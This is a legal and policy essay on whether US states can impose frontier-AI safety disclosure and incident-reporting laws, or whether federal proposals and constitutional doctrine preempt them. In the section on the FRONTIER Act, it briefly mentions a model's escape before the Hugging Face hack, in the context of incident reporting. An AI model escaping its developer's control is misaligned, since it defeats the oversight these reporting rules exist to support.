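The capacity objection was a strong one against SB 1047. If the attorney general had tried to block a model because it gave too much help with a pathogen, the court would have had to judge how much the model added to what a terrorist could already do. The best evidence about terrorists' abilities might have been classified and unavailable to both the developer and the state.

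A disclosure law requires a much easier judgment from the state. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to having outside biologists test each new model, and to delaying release if the model helps beginners with certain laboratory steps. A state lawyer can find out whether the tests took place and whether the developer released the model despite a bad result. She doesn't need to know which foreign groups are interested in a pathogen. The facts she needs are in the developer's records, and the developer knows them better than any intelligence agency does.

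A developer may need secret information to know which tests to run, which is presumably why OpenAI asked for classified threat intelligence. But the federal government can share that intelligence whether or not California requires the developer to publish a framework.

States would still have trouble with some parts of the job. An official can confirm that a developer kept its promises without being able to judge whether the promises were good. If an incident report describes an attack by a foreign intelligence service, the state's emergency office will need federal help to understand and respond to it. Officials without security clearances may also fail to recognize that several harmless-looking facts become sensitive when combined. Developers can redact their published frameworks for national security, but they have the same problem unless a federal agency advises them.

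These are good reasons for state and federal officials to cooperate, and perhaps for a federal agency to review sensitive material before publication, but they don't show that states can't run a disclosure law. The staffing problem is also smaller than it was under SB 1047, because New York and Illinois charge large developers for the regulator's costs and Illinois leaves much of the checking to private auditors.

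The claim that the federal government has the capacity to manage catastrophic AI risk also needs evidence. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress ensure "sufficient technical capacity" in the national-security agencies, which suggests that the administration did not take that capacity for granted. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, welcomed an earlier plan for federal evaluations of national-security risks in frontier models, but cautioned that its value would depend on how agencies implemented it. The federal government has a permanent advantage in classified intelligence, but its advantage in technical expertise depends on hiring people who understand frontier models.

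### Whether one state is choosing for everyone

Ball and Rozenshtein's point about representation is strongest against a state ban on release. If California had kept a model off the market because of its biological risks, it could have delayed a medical use that people in Ohio wanted, and Ohioans could not have voted out the legislators responsible. A disclosure law doesn't change who decides whether to release a model. It also gives Ohioans and their members of Congress information they can use to argue for a different national policy.

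If states can't regulate and there is no binding federal rule, the developer's executives, whom voters did not elect, decide how much risk to accept. Ball and Rozenshtein can answer that national representatives chose this arrangement by declining to regulate. But Congress has also declined to preempt state laws. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, but it never became law. If Congress's failure to regulate expresses the national will, it is not obvious why its failure to stop the states doesn't as well.

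### From national importance to a bar on the states

Frazier supports the last premise with the history of the founding. Under the Articles of Confederation, states harmed one another's trade and Congress was too weak to stop them, so the Constitution gave the national government more power. Frazier also cites *Federalist No. 23*, in which Hamilton argued that the federal power over defense should have no limits fixed in advance. But a broad federal power is not necessarily exclusive. In *Federalist No. 32*, where he set out his test for exclusive powers, Hamilton explained that the states kept every power the Constitution had not made exclusively federal.

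The cases Frazier cites on the equality of the states don't supply the support his argument lacks. *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), for example, limited Congress's ability to treat states differently under the Voting Rights Act, but it did not stop a large state from passing laws that affect people elsewhere. His argument also depends on the proposition that federal inaction does not permit state action, but the only authority in the footnote to his testimony is a law review article that he cites as taking the opposite view.

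His principle would also cover much ordinary state regulation, because he would make the federal government solely responsible for matters that affect the country's economic stability. California chartered Silicon Valley Bank and supervised it alongside the Federal Reserve. When the bank failed in March 2023, federal officials treated its failure as a danger to the whole financial system, but that did not make California's supervision unconstitutional.

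A developer would do better to start with *Cooley v. Board of Wardens* (1852). The Supreme Court upheld Pennsylvania's rules on harbor pilots, but it added that only Congress may regulate subjects of commerce that are national by nature or need a single uniform rule. It applied this idea against Illinois in *Wabash, St. Louis & Pacific Railway v. Illinois* (1886). A railroad had violated Illinois law by charging more to carry goods to New York from one Illinois town than from another that was farther away. The Court held that the state could not regulate even the Illinois part of an interstate journey, although Congress did not set up a system for regulating railroad rates until the following year.

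*Wabash* shows that the Constitution sometimes bars states from regulating even before Congress acts, as Frazier's argument requires. But the Court worried that every state along the route would set its own terms for a single trip. Disclosure laws don't create that problem, because a developer can satisfy all three states by meeting the strictest requirement on each point. A developer would have a much better case if one state required a safeguard that another prohibited, since no single model could then comply with both.

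That would still be an argument about trade, not about bioweapons or China. A developer who wants to argue that the states are legally excluded because frontier AI is a national security matter has to look beyond the commerce cases to the ones about foreign affairs.

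## The case for state action while Congress does not act

Many supporters of the state laws would welcome a good federal one, but they oppose blocking the states before Congress decides what to require. Scott Wiener, the Democrat who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 in the California Senate, made this objection in a speech in Washington in February 2026. He called it absurd for Congress to tell the states that it won't do anything about AI and "you're not allowed to do anything about it either", according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026).

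The United States has no federal regulator of frontier models, yet most advocates of federal control compare California with one. Such a regulator, with specialist staff and access to classified intelligence, might well do better than three state governments. But if a court struck down SB 53 now, no federal agency would take over, and a developer could stop publishing its safety framework.

Congress came closest to creating this gap in 2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, Alvarez (2025) warns against reading too much into that margin, because she thinks the measure failed over its drafting rather than near-unanimous opposition to the idea. Alvarez, who works at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also blames technology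 companies for the patchwork of state laws they complain about, because they have often opposed federal privacy bills that would have set a single national standard.

Without SB 53, people could still sue a developer for negligence, and some federal laws written for other purposes would still apply, so describing the choice as "state rules or none" overstates it a little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested around the time he vetoed SB 1047, also acknowledges that many companies had published safety frameworks before any state required them. But a company can abandon a voluntary framework whenever it becomes inconvenient, so the state laws matter most when a developer would rather not have a framework.

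### What Congress has done with earlier technologies

In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, writes that the 2025 moratorium had no precedent. The only comparably broad bans on state law he has come across were part of an extensive federal regulatory scheme. States can't set their own requirements for medical devices, for example, but the Food and Drug Administration regulates those devices in great detail.

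The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is a partial exception, because it displaced state rules without replacing them with equally heavy federal ones. But Congress had decades of experience with air travel by then, and it left most state aviation law in place, including rules on airport zoning and damaged luggage. It had also concluded that competition would serve passengers better than state or federal regulation. Bullock points out that most supporters of the AI moratorium did not make that argument about AI, and instead promised to write federal rules later.

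Custom doesn't bind Congress, but *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that the Supreme Court requires a federal scheme that regulates private conduct before Congress can preempt state law. The leading case, *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), seems to require less. The Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting, because the law gave orders to state legislatures and did not regulate private actors. But it approved of the Airline Deregulation Act, which it read as giving carriers a right to operate free of certain state rules. Congress could probably write an AI statute the same way, by giving developers a right to train models without state interference.

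The Carnegie study is more useful on timing. It describes several occasions on which Congress displaced state law on a new technology or product:

| Subject | What came first | What Congress put in place | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air safety, 1958 | Fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules | A federal aviation agency and uniform rules for airspace | Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 |
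| Car emissions, 1965 and 1967 | California's limits, then proposals in New York and Pennsylvania | National emission standards | Only California could seek a waiver to set its own |
| Food labels, 1990 | A wave of state labeling bills in the late 1980s | Strict national labeling rules | States could enforce the rules but not change them |
| Labels on genetically modified food, 2016 | A Vermont law and bills in about half the states | A much weaker national standard | Vermont lost its rule less than a month after it took effect |

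States regulated cars and food before Congress did, and that is partly why Congress acted. Carmakers initially argued that California's smog was a special case and that no other state needed emissions limits. They asked for national standards only when other large states began considering their own. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress is most likely to regulate when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than one federal rule.

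This strengthens the argument for state action, because it suggests that state laws can help bring about a federal law. If Congress bars the states first, developers lose much of their reason to accept federal regulation. Bullock adds that Congress would also lose the chance to learn from experience which state rules work and which are a nuisance.

State laws don't reliably lead to federal ones, though. California passed a comprehensive privacy law in 2018 and many states followed, but Congress still has not. And when Congress does act, it may protect people less than the states would have. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of cigarettes. A South Dakota bill would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack, while the federal rule that took effect in 1966 required only a line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Weaker federal regulation then preempted the states' efforts to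 do more.

An electricity case from the 1920s is also an awkward precedent for state action. Rhode Island regulators had raised the price that a local utility charged a company in Massachusetts. In *Public Utilities Commission v. Attleboro Steam & Electric* (1927), the Supreme Court held that only Congress could regulate such a sale, which Congress did not do until 1935. As in *Wabash*, the absence of federal regulation did not save the state's rule. A developer with a good constitutional argument against SB 53 could therefore win even if the result was no regulation at all.

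Neither study argues for leaving frontier AI to the states permanently. Bullock thinks the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development, because so much of it is interstate commerce. Fu and Phillips-Robins say the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development and its extreme risks. They disagree with the moratorium's supporters mainly about what Congress should do first.

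### Why the states should act

**States bear the harm.** In November 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose adding AI preemption to the annual defense bill. He described SB 53 as a protection against "catastrophic harms to our state, its people, and our environment" (California Attorney General (2025)). If someone used a model to start an outbreak in Los Angeles, county hospitals and state emergency officials would have to deal with it from the first day, whatever the federal government did. Bommasani and colleagues call keeping citizens safe a fundamental obligation of the states.

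This connects the laws to the police power, but it doesn't show that they prevent any harm. It applies equally to every other state. Bommasani and colleagues concede that a state can't contain software or a biological threat within its borders the way it can contain what a building code regulates.

**States can legislate sooner.** Bonta argues in his letter that the federal system lets states "respond swiftly" to new technologies. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, and New York and Illinois enacted their own laws within the next ten months. Criticizing a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, told the panel that Keith covered in December 2026 that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center didn't expect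 one by then.

States can also correct their laws faster. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that many state legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year, while amending a federal law can take years even when most people agree on the change.

Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to show the harm that delay can cause. Researchers were warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student's program, meant only to count the machines on the network, spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Policymakers dealt with such incidents one at a time until the insecure design was too widespread to replace. But bad rules can become entrenched too, as Bullock notes, and acting quickly helps only if a state is willing to revise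 what it got wrong. Colorado replaced its AI Act before the act took effect, which suggests that the state can correct a mistake but also that its first attempt was flawed.

**Published information also serves federal agencies.** Critics say that SB 53 lets companies grade themselves. Wiener replied in his Washington speech that the public and outside experts do the grading, and that if a company has poor safety protocols "the world will know". Bommasani and colleagues explain that governments can also use this kind of information when they buy AI, design policy and decide where to direct limited enforcement staff. A Pentagon official choosing between two suppliers could compare their frameworks, and a congressional committee could find out which precautions most developers already take.

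Incident reports may be more valuable to federal agencies than frameworks, but they are harder to obtain. Bommasani and colleagues recommend sharing them with agencies that have the relevant expertise. The states' confidentiality rules may slow this sharing, and developers may also fail to report incidents. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of bad reactions to vaccines. A federal reporting law could solve the confidentiality problem, but probably not the failure to report.

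**Voters can hold state officials responsible.** If SB 53 turns out badly, Californians know who wrote it, who signed it and who must enforce it. When Congress does nothing, each member can claim to have wanted a better bill. Wiener said of his own bills that "we tried one approach, the governor vetoed it", and the legislature tried another.

Opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't end Fiefia's career in a Republican state. Four months after the White House came out against his frontier AI bill, he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast. Primaries depend on many things, so this doesn't prove that voters liked the bill. Lau and colleagues report that an NBC exit poll in November found that AI and data centers weighed heavily on the choices of more than half of voters, though some of them were probably thinking about electricity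 bills rather than biological weapons.

State politicians' opposition to preemption is also broad and hard to interpret. In June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the three-year freeze, in an effort led by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican (Senator Michael Moore's office, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026). But the letter stressed harms to children, workers and communities (MacKenzie, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*), so a legislator could sign it and still want the federal government to handle catastrophic risk. Fiefia, who signed, takes roughly that position.

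### Whether California decides for everyone

The argument about voters leads back to Ball and Rozenshtein's objection that only Californians can vote out the people responsible, which is the hardest objection to answer. Supporters of the newer laws have three replies, some better than others.

The best reply from supporters of state action is that a disclosure law doesn't change the model. Although a developer must follow the framework it publishes, and will usually follow it nationwide, it writes that framework itself and can change it later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

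They also point out that Congress can override California at any time. The Vermont case shows that Congress can act quickly when a state rule alarms a national industry. But an override would be difficult at the moment. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January, so a bill to stop the states would need 16 Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster even if every Republican supported it. California's choice therefore stands unless a large national majority objects, so the lack of an override does not show that the country has agreed to it.

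The last reply is that other states have reached the same conclusion. New York and Illinois have passed laws, Fiefia's bill in Utah used the same computing threshold as SB 53, and The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. This is a good answer to the complaint about a patchwork, but a weaker one to the objection about representation, because only about a fifth of Americans live in the three states that have passed laws. If the Constitution excluded the states from the subject, their agreement would not matter, because all of their laws on it would be invalid.

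Suppose that California required a licence to release a frontier model, or allowed an official to order a developer to shut one down. The first reply would fail completely, because California's refusal could keep a model from everyone in the country, and its shutdown order could take away a model that a hospital in Ohio was already using. The argument from convergence would fail too. Two states could adopt the same licensing test and still disagree about whether a particular model passes, so each additional state would give another set of officials a veto.

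Congress could still override such a law, but a developer would not recover the months it had lost while Congress debated. The comparison with having no rules would also be less persuasive, because a mistaken shutdown could do great harm to people in other states, whereas even a useless disclosure duty burdens them very little. A supporter of state licensing would have to argue that the danger was serious and close enough to justify imposing that risk on people who had no vote in that state.

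In September 2026, the three legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws called on AI companies to agree to slow development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with independent checks on compliance, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* from Senator Scott Wiener's office. They said the agreement would not replace state or federal action. But none of their laws allows a state to order such a slowdown, and they have not asked their states for that power in response to the Hugging Face hack.

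## Proposals for a federal floor or a temporary federal ceiling

Some people who want Congress to take charge of frontier AI would still leave the states a role. A few favor a federal floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed. Others would restrict states only for a fixed period. A federal ceiling bars states from exceeding the federal standard, however strict or lax it is. A moratorium bars state laws for a set time, with or without a federal rule to replace them. All of these designs would need a new statute.

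### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint published in June 2026, proposes that Congress turn the rules common to California, New York and Illinois into federal law. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism" because the states developed the rules first and Congress would then adopt them. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and hire independent auditors every year, as the Illinois act already provides.

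The blueprint would also require government evaluation of the most capable models before release, which no state requires. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests models by agreement with developers, would do the evaluations. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation.

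Once this federal law was in place, Congress would preempt state laws on the same risks. The blueprint gives no end date, so the ceiling would be permanent, and states would keep experimenting only in other areas, such as youth protection and energy. The blueprint is still a large change from the voluntary testing that OpenAI offered in 2025. Anthropic also preferred federal rules, but it endorsed the state law SB 53 in September 2025 because it expected AI to advance before Washington reached agreement.

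OpenAI credits the states with working out the rules but would stop states from improving those rules, and expects CAISI to update the standards instead. The risk is that states could not fill gaps in the federal law. For example, the blueprint would have companies report incidents "involving deployed models", while the state laws also cover models that a company uses only internally. Under the blueprint's wording, a developer might not have to report an escape like the one before the Hugging Face hack if the model was unreleased.

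### The Great American AI Act

Two days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its three-year preemption would have covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but left states free to regulate how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds that they would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months.

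Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. But Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three state laws.

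The federal rules would have been weaker than some state laws in at least one respect. Developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident that posed no imminent danger, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). California has the same deadline, but New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, so developers there would have had 12 more days to report. This supports ARI president Brad Carson's complaint that the draft would turn the existing floor into a federal ceiling.

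Broadband Breakfast reported that the federal transparency and audit requirements, like the ban on state laws, would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Both sides would have had a reason to negotiate again, because developers would want to keep their protection from state laws and safety advocates would want to keep the audits. If Congress deadlocked, both the protection and the audits would end. California could start enforcing SB 53 again, but a state that had put off writing a law would be three years behind.

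*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the software trade group BSA supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, was among the groups that criticized its preemption clause. Some Republicans objected too. Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption so sweeping that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

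### The FRONTIER Act

According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Obernolte and Trahan split the draft up by subject because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They introduced the safety rules on July 23 as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations but measures a developer's size differently. A developer counts as large if, over the past 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It counts as very large if, over the same period, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, said in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that tying the duties to development spending would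 spare smaller companies unnecessary red tape.

All frontier developers would report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and would tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if someone's life was in imminent danger. Large developers would publish safety frameworks and hire auditors every year to check that they had followed them. Very large developers would also need a licensed auditor to assess, at least every six months, whether their safeguards were good enough. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

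Parts of this proposal are stricter than any of the three state laws. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, and an official could suspend a model, a power none of the three states grants. A federal ceiling can therefore be stricter than the state rules it replaces, but states could not strengthen it later if it turned out to be too weak.

Section 9(b) sets the ceiling by barring states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits or disclosure about catastrophic risks. This is narrower than the ban in the June draft. California's law on training-data summaries, which Trahan's office said the June draft would preempt, would probably survive. But the June ban was temporary, while section 9(b) has no expiry date.

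The bill does not define "new", so California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because they have applied since January 2026. It would probably lose, since the clause also covers enforcement of existing laws, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets. California also could not rely on the presumption against preemption, because section 9(b) is an express preemption clause.

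The bill would preserve four kinds of state law:

- generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers;
- rules for people and companies that deploy or use AI, as long as they impose no duties on developers about building, testing or releasing models;
- protections for minors;
- rules about the AI that state governments buy and use.

California could therefore continue its public nuisance suit against OpenAI and could refuse to buy a model unless the developer disclosed certain test results. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and could sue to enforce the federal reporting rules. A suit by the U.S. attorney general over the same violations would pause the states' suits. The 1990 food-labeling law gave states a similar role.

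The bill would require only frontier developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department, but it would bar states from requiring any AI developer to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". If thieves stole the weights of a specialized biology model trained with a tenth of the threshold computing power, the bill would not require the developer to report the theft, and it would stop a state from requiring a report. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it did not cover smaller, specialized models like this one.

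### Trahan's revision and the election

On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would change section 9(b) to "floor preemption". Federal law would override only state laws that are less protective, Broadband Breakfast reports. She had not released the full text by November 29. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The revised bill would also require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones with little human involvement.

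The November election made it easier for her to do so. In September, according to Saxena, Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing on H.R. 9925 in November and a House vote in December. The bill will expire with the current Congress in January, when Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats. If she reintroduces it with a floor, the House could pass it without any Republican votes.

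Trahan would still need Republican votes to make the bill law. With 56 Democrats in the Senate, at least four Republicans would have to help end a filibuster. President Trump could then veto the bill. The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with letting states add stricter rules. With every member voting and every Democrat in favor, an override would still need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Obernolte's support could matter a great deal if it persuaded other Republicans to back the bill.

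A floor also gives developers less reason to support the bill, because states could keep adding rules. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said the objective was a consistent national standard, not preemption "for its own sake." A floor would provide that standard only if no state exceeded it.

Doug Fiefia of Utah would leave cross-border catastrophic risks to the federal government, but he plans to reintroduce his state frontier AI bill in the coming session. These positions are compatible if the state law would apply only until Congress acts. His 2026 bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast. It would also have let whistleblowers sue and required developers of popular chatbots to publish plans for protecting children.

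Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, Utah could keep the child-protection plans and probably the whistleblower provision, but not the safety plans or incident reports. Trahan's floor would not preserve Utah's 15-day reporting deadline, because it is weaker than the federal 72-hour deadline. Fiefia would need a stricter bill to benefit from the floor. His complaint about a three-year freeze applies to the June draft, but the bill introduced in July would exclude Utah indefinitely.

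### One incident under each design

Suppose federal law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and one state gives them 24. A developer learns of an incident at 9 a.m. on a Monday. In the table, each moratorium lasts three years, Congress does not renew it, and the state does not repeal its law.

| Design | Deadline during the first three years | Deadline afterward |
|---|---|---|
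| Permanent federal ceiling | Thursday, 9 a.m., to the federal government | The same |
| Federal floor | Tuesday, 9 a.m., to the state, and Thursday, 9 a.m., to the federal government | The same |
| Moratorium with a permanent federal deadline | Thursday, 9 a.m., to the federal government | Tuesday to the state and Thursday to the federal government |
| Moratorium with a federal deadline that also expires | Thursday, 9 a.m., to the federal government | Tuesday, 9 a.m., to the state only |
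| Moratorium with no federal deadline | None | Tuesday, 9 a.m., to the state only |

Under a floor, the developer might send both governments the same report on Tuesday. The strictest state would then set the working deadline for incidents anywhere in the country, a mild version of what Ball and Rozenshtein objected to. A shorter deadline is not always better, since engineers may still be containing the problem on the first day and may misunderstand what happened. But if Congress treats faster reporting as more protective, a 24-hour deadline would clearly count as more protective than a 72-hour one.

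### Deciding which audit rule is "more protective"

Audit requirements are harder to rank by strictness. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would choose and pay its own licensed auditor, who would report on the adequacy of its safeguards at least twice a year. Keith reports that Utah legislators are considering how to prevent the conflicts of interest that arise when companies select and pay their auditors. If Utah assigned each developer an auditor, paid from a common fund, who visited once a year and checked only whether the company had followed its own framework, its audits would be less frequent and narrower than the federal ones, but developers would not choose their auditors.

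Utah's auditor would have less reason to please the company, but would audit it less often and answer an easier question. Which rule protects people better depends on whether lenient auditors or infrequent, shallow audits are the bigger problem. There is little experience to settle that, because the first state audit requirement, in Illinois, does not start until 2028.

Congress would also have to decide whether courts should compare whole laws or individual provisions. Illinois would require an audit of a frontier developer that earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI development over three years. The FRONTIER Act would not, because the developer spent less than $1 billion. If a court compared the laws as a whole, it might find the federal one more protective and rule that it displaces the Illinois act, leaving this developer with no audit requirement. If the court compared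 them provision by provision, the Illinois requirement would probably survive for this developer.

Congress and federal agencies have compared state rules with federal ones both as a whole and provision by provision. Under the Clean Air Act, California's car emission standards must be at least as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate". California makes that judgment itself, and the Environmental Protection Agency can reject the judgment only if it is arbitrary. Federal medical privacy rules preserve individual state provisions that are "more stringent" and define what that means for particular matters, such as a patient's access to records.

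For frontier AI, Congress could give the decision to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run most of the FRONTIER Act's program. That official would have technical staff, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint him or her, and an administration hostile to state AI laws could use the position to strike them down. Judges would be more independent but slower, and courts in different parts of the country could disagree about the same law.

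Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave direct disagreements to ordinary conflict preemption, which might avoid the ranking. A developer could comply with both the federal audit rule and the imagined Utah one by admitting two auditors, so both rules would normally stand. The two audits would duplicate some work, but common standards could reduce this. Schruers proposed drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization to define what an AI audit measures, and OpenAI wants standards that would let audits work across jurisdictions. A developer could then give both auditors the same test results, even if Utah and the federal government disagreed about whose rule was better.

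## Whether the foreign-affairs power already excludes these state laws

None of these designs is law yet, so a developer that wants to stop complying with SB 53 now needs a basis in existing federal law. The Supreme Court's foreign-affairs cases are the obvious place to look. In those cases the Court struck down a Pennsylvania registration scheme for foreigners, an Oregon inheritance rule, a Massachusetts purchasing policy and, in 2003, a California law that, like SB 53, forced companies to disclose information.

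The Constitution does not mention "foreign affairs", so courts infer a general federal power over them from particular powers, such as making treaties, receiving ambassadors and regulating foreign commerce, and from the clauses that forbid states to make treaties or wage war. A challenger can try to show that a state law conflicts with a federal statute, conflicts with an agreement or policy of the President, or intrudes on foreign relations even though the federal government has not acted. The third is the hardest to prove, and it is the only one that would support the claim that the Constitution itself excludes the states.

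### Conflict with a federal statute

In 1939 Pennsylvania required adult foreigners to register with the state every year, pay a dollar and carry an identity card that the police could ask to see. Congress passed its own registration law the next year, which did not make foreigners carry a card. In *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), the Supreme Court blocked the Pennsylvania law by 6 votes to 3. A foreigner could have obeyed both laws, but the Court thought that Congress wanted to know who was in the country without exposing them to constant police checks, and that Pennsylvania's law was an obstacle to that purpose. The Court also stressed that one state's mistreatment of foreigners could draw the whole country into a dispute with another nation. It left open whether Pennsylvania could have registered foreigners if Congress had never acted.

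*Hines* gives a developer little help today, because Congress has passed no law on frontier safety for SB 53 to obstruct. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours and did not mention state law, a developer could cite *Hines* to argue that Congress had decided how heavy the reporting burden should be, and that a state's 24-hour deadline interfered with that decision. An explicit floor like the one Trahan proposes would prevent that argument.

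Massachusetts lost for similar reasons in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000). In June 1996 it barred its agencies, with a few exceptions, from buying from companies that did business in Burma, to protest the military government's abuses. According to the opinion, 34 members of the trade association that sued were on the state's blacklist, and three members pulled out of Burma after the law passed. Three months after Massachusetts acted, Congress imposed its own sanctions. It cut off most aid, let the President ban new American investment if repression continued, and told him to work with other countries on a plan for democracy. He could waive any of the sanctions for national security reasons.

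All nine justices agreed that the state law was invalid. The Court found that it obstructed the federal one in three ways:

- The President could offer to lift the federal sanctions as a reward for reform, but he could not lift the Massachusetts ones, which had no end date.
- Massachusetts penalized business that Congress had deliberately left alone, including existing investments, and penalized foreign companies as well as American ones.
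- Foreign governments protested and filed complaints at the World Trade Organization, which made it harder for the President to get their help.

Massachusetts replied that both laws had the same goal, and that Congress would have expressly preempted state sanctions if it objected to them. The Court rejected both arguments. It said Congress may have left out a preemption clause because it expected courts to apply the usual rules. A state law that obstructs a federal statute can therefore be preempted even if the statute has no such clause.

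The Court did not decide whether Massachusetts would have lost without the federal sanctions. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Affirmance* had listed that as a separate question, along with whether the state's law violated Congress's power over foreign commerce. *Foreign Affairs Federalism and Well-Meaning Mischief* (2000), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, criticized this narrow ruling for leaving states free to keep trying to run their own foreign policies.

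### Conflict with the President's policy

In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers doing business in the state to disclose details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. An insurer that refused could lose its licence. Washington University's summary of the case, *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), explains that California acted after complaints that insurers regularly denied the claims of Holocaust victims.

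President Clinton was dealing with the same claims through diplomacy. In 2000 he agreed with Germany that a German foundation would compensate victims and that an international commission, which insurers had joined voluntarily, would handle the insurance claims. In return, the United States promised to try to persuade state governments to leave the matter to the foundation. The Court ruled 5–4 that California's threats undercut the President's decision to rely on cooperation. As a FindLaw commentary points out, none of his agreements with Germany, Austria or France specifically ruled out state disclosure laws. The four dissenters thought the lack of such a provision should have saved the California law.

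*Garamendi* is the developer's best precedent, because the majority accepted that a duty merely to disclose information can interfere with diplomacy. But the insurers in that case relied on an agreement with a foreign government about the very claims California was pursuing, and the United States has no comparable agreement about AI safety frameworks. The majority also doubted that California was really trying to protect insurance buyers, because the law covered only European policies more than half a century old. That reason for doubt doesn't apply to SB 53, which covers models that Californians use now.

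Five years later the Court showed that the President can't override state law just by announcing a foreign policy. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States violated a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexican prisoners that they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush sent a memorandum telling state courts to give those prisoners the new hearings the ruling required. Texas refused José Medellín, who was on death row, a hearing because under its own rules he had raised the treaty too late.

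In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court ruled 6–3 for Texas. It held that the treaties did not make the international ruling enforceable in American courts without a statute, and that the President could not make it enforceable on his own. The Court treated *Garamendi* as part of a narrow tradition, which Congress had long accepted, of presidents settling Americans' claims against foreign countries. That tradition would not cover a president's declaration that SB 53 was helping China, and the declaration alone would not release a developer from the law.

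### State laws that face no federal rule

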